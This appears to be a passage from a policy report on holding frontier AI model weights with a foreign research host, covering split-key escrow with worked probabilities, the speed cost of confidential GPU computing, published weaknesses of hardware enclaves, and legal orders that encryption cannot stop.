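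The parties must agree on the session schedule and the clearing of memory when they sign, because wiping a machine in response to an order may be obstruction. Once an order arrives, the host's lawyer should decide whether the current session can end on schedule. Declining to open another session is usually less legally risky for the developer than deleting the deposit, because the encrypted file and the key both still exist. A court can still order the developer to use the key.

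### Splitting the key among several holders

A developer can split the key so that no one person can open the deposit. In a two-of-three scheme, three holders each have a share, any two of them together can decrypt the weights, and a single share reveals nothing about the key.

The method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The developer picks a line that starts at 7 and rises by 4 at each step, and gives the holders its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The holders of 11 and 19 can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, so it rises by 4 per step and must start at 7. The holder of 15 alone cannot tell where it starts. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret. A three-of-five scheme uses a curve that three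 points determine.

Suppose each holder has a 0.1 chance of being under an order to give up a share, and the orders are independent. In a two-of-three scheme, officials succeed if they compel exactly two holders, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

In a three-of-five scheme, they must compel three, four or five holders:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

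The risk therefore falls from 10% with one holder to 2.8% or about 0.9%. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows how much a developer can reduce the risk by using several holders in different countries.

Most of the gain depends on independence. If one government can reach two of the three holders and has a 0.1 chance of ordering both to cooperate, that government alone has a 0.1 chance of opening the weights, the same as with a single host. It doesn't matter where the third holder lives. With five holders, a government that can reach two of them still needs a third. If the other three remain independent, the total risk is

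0.1 × (1 − 0.9³) + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0271 + 0.0009 = 0.028,

the same as for a two-of-three scheme with fully independent holders. A developer that isn't sure its holders are independent has reason to choose five. It should put each holder through the same five questions as the host, since two trustees in different countries may use the same American cloud company.

The same thresholds can block legitimate research, because a holder may lose a share, go on holiday, disapprove of a project or receive an order not to cooperate. If each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1, again independently, the risks are:

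| Shares needed | Officials can open the weights | Researchers cannot open the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Two of two | 1% | 19% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring every share of a split key gives the most protection against officials but is the least reliable arrangement. In the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and all three parts were needed. One trustee lost his, so nobody could read the results and the association had to annul the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes. The association will now require two of the three parts, according to NDTV.

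#### Who should have the shares

A developer with the only key can stop any project by refusing to open a session, whether because the findings are embarrassing or because its own government asks it to. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that British officials were concerned when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute before release. With a developer-held key, the same thing could happen to a model that the host already has, which removes much of the reason to keep a copy abroad.

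One compromise gives the developer, the host and a trustee appointed by the research funder one key share each. Any two can open a session, so the host and the trustee can continue without the developer. This also means the developer cannot veto a legal demand that compels both of them. A developer will probably accept this arrangement more readily for an older model. The agreement can limit the reasons for refusing a session, but a contract cannot make a developer break its own government's rules.

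The key shares should be combined only inside the enclave. If an employee combines them on a laptop, that employee briefly has the whole key and becomes a single target again.

### What the protection costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown from protected hardware vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that an H100 lost 4–8% of its throughput, and less with larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested models of 7 billion and 30 billion parameters and reports that the unprotected machine did about 11–21% more work than the protected one. It suggests reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

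The newest figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. On Nvidia's B200 chips, a 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and 3% on eight. Untuned standard software typically lost 30–40%, and about 50% in one case. Training lost 10–13%. The paper also cites reports of 40–87% losses for untuned software running other models under heavy load.

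Most of the slowdown comes from communication, since the chips calculate almost as fast with protection as without it. Each instruction that the main processor sends to a GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a step with about 181 instructions took 2.4 times as long with protection when the processor sent them separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one bundle.

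Researchers who pause a model at each layer to read or change its activations break up those bundles, so they should probably plan for a slowdown well above 3%. Nvidia also disables some profiling tools in protected mode because they could leak data.

Model size is a harder limit. Protected mode covers up to eight linked B200 or B300 chips, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Eight B200s have 8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, too little for a 2-terabyte model. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would halve the file but slightly change the model that researchers study. Eight B300s have more memory, but a 2-terabyte model would leave little of it free. If the model spans several machines, protected mode blocks the usual direct transfers between their GPUs, so the data must take a slower route.

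*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes protected hardware as workable now for smaller and distilled models but not yet for frontier-scale systems. The B200 results suggest that this gap is narrowing, since Asad and Grunseid also ran a model with 397 billion parameters. The results don't show that a host could run the largest closed models on protected hardware.

### Known weaknesses of protected hardware

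Chip makers promise the least protection against someone with physical access to the machine, which a host has. SecurityWeek reports that in 2025, researchers with physical access defeated current Intel and AMD protections and, through them, Nvidia's attestation. Intel (2025) said its product is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. A state that can order a host to open its server room may have the necessary access, though it would also need specialists.

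Some attacks need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw that let a dishonest operator read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued updates. The developer should set its key server to reject machines without the latest fixes, and to reject old versions of the enclave program once someone finds a fault in them.

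Attestation also doesn't prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research in which an attacker could redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. Where the weights are held determines which government's police can enter the building, so a developer would want to inspect the site and record which chips are there.

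Everyone must still trust the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and the US government might ask a court to make one of them help with a false attestation. The Apple cases did not settle whether a judge would agree. A Swiss host with Swiss staff and its own machines would still depend on these companies.

### Orders that encryption does not stop

A state can order the host to change its system, for example with a British technical capability notice. A developer that encrypts the weights for its own protection can argue that the power to have encryption removed does not cover that encryption, because it was not added on the host's behalf. This argument appears to be untested, and a developer that serves British customers may itself be an operator subject to such notices.

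The developer's home state can order it to supply the key, but this adds little risk because the same state can already demand the original weights. The host state gains a new way to get the weights only if it can compel the developer or enough other key holders. A developer with an office in the host country should therefore keep its key server and the staff who manage the key elsewhere, although the office may still give local courts some power over the company.

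Officials can also order the host to put their questions to the model during a session, because the enclave runs the approved program no matter who types the questions. The developer can make this harder by giving each researcher a personal login key that the host's staff don't have.

Encryption also does not prevent a freeze. The operator of protected hardware can still stop or restart it, as Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges. The developer can keep frozen weights unreadable by withholding the key, but the research still stops.

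### Depositing less

A developer can reduce the harm from a successful government demand by depositing a smaller, less valuable model with the host instead of its frontier model. The smaller model fits more easily into protected hardware, and a government that copies it does not get the frontier weights. Researchers can use it to develop methods, but they cannot assume that a larger model represents concepts in the same way or has the same hidden dangerous abilities.

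The access researchers need depends on their question. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), text answers alone support only limited evaluation. With the probabilities of chosen answers, researchers can compare models and do some research into how they work. Full weights support evaluation, comparison and many studies of a model's internals. Studying how training shaped a model may also require the training data and earlier versions of the model, which an ordinary deposit doesn't include.

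If a study needs only one overall result, the host may not need to return anything else. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the owner send an encrypted model to protected hardware, which publishes one combined result and a signed statement of which model and test produced it. This leaves very little for officials to demand from the evaluator, but the method suits fixed tests, and the prototype could run only smaller models.

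For research on a model's internals, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run a service that returns only activations or other measurements. The host then has no weights to hand over. Officials can still demand the measurements, which may show how the model handles dangerous questions. The developer can also still switch the service off.

The developer could instead deposit a fixed set of recorded measurements, so that researchers can repeat an analysis even if the service closes. At 2 megabytes per token, a million tokens would fill 2 terabytes, as much space as the weights. Researchers could study that record for years, but they could not ask the model a new question, change an activation to see the effect, or fine-tune it.
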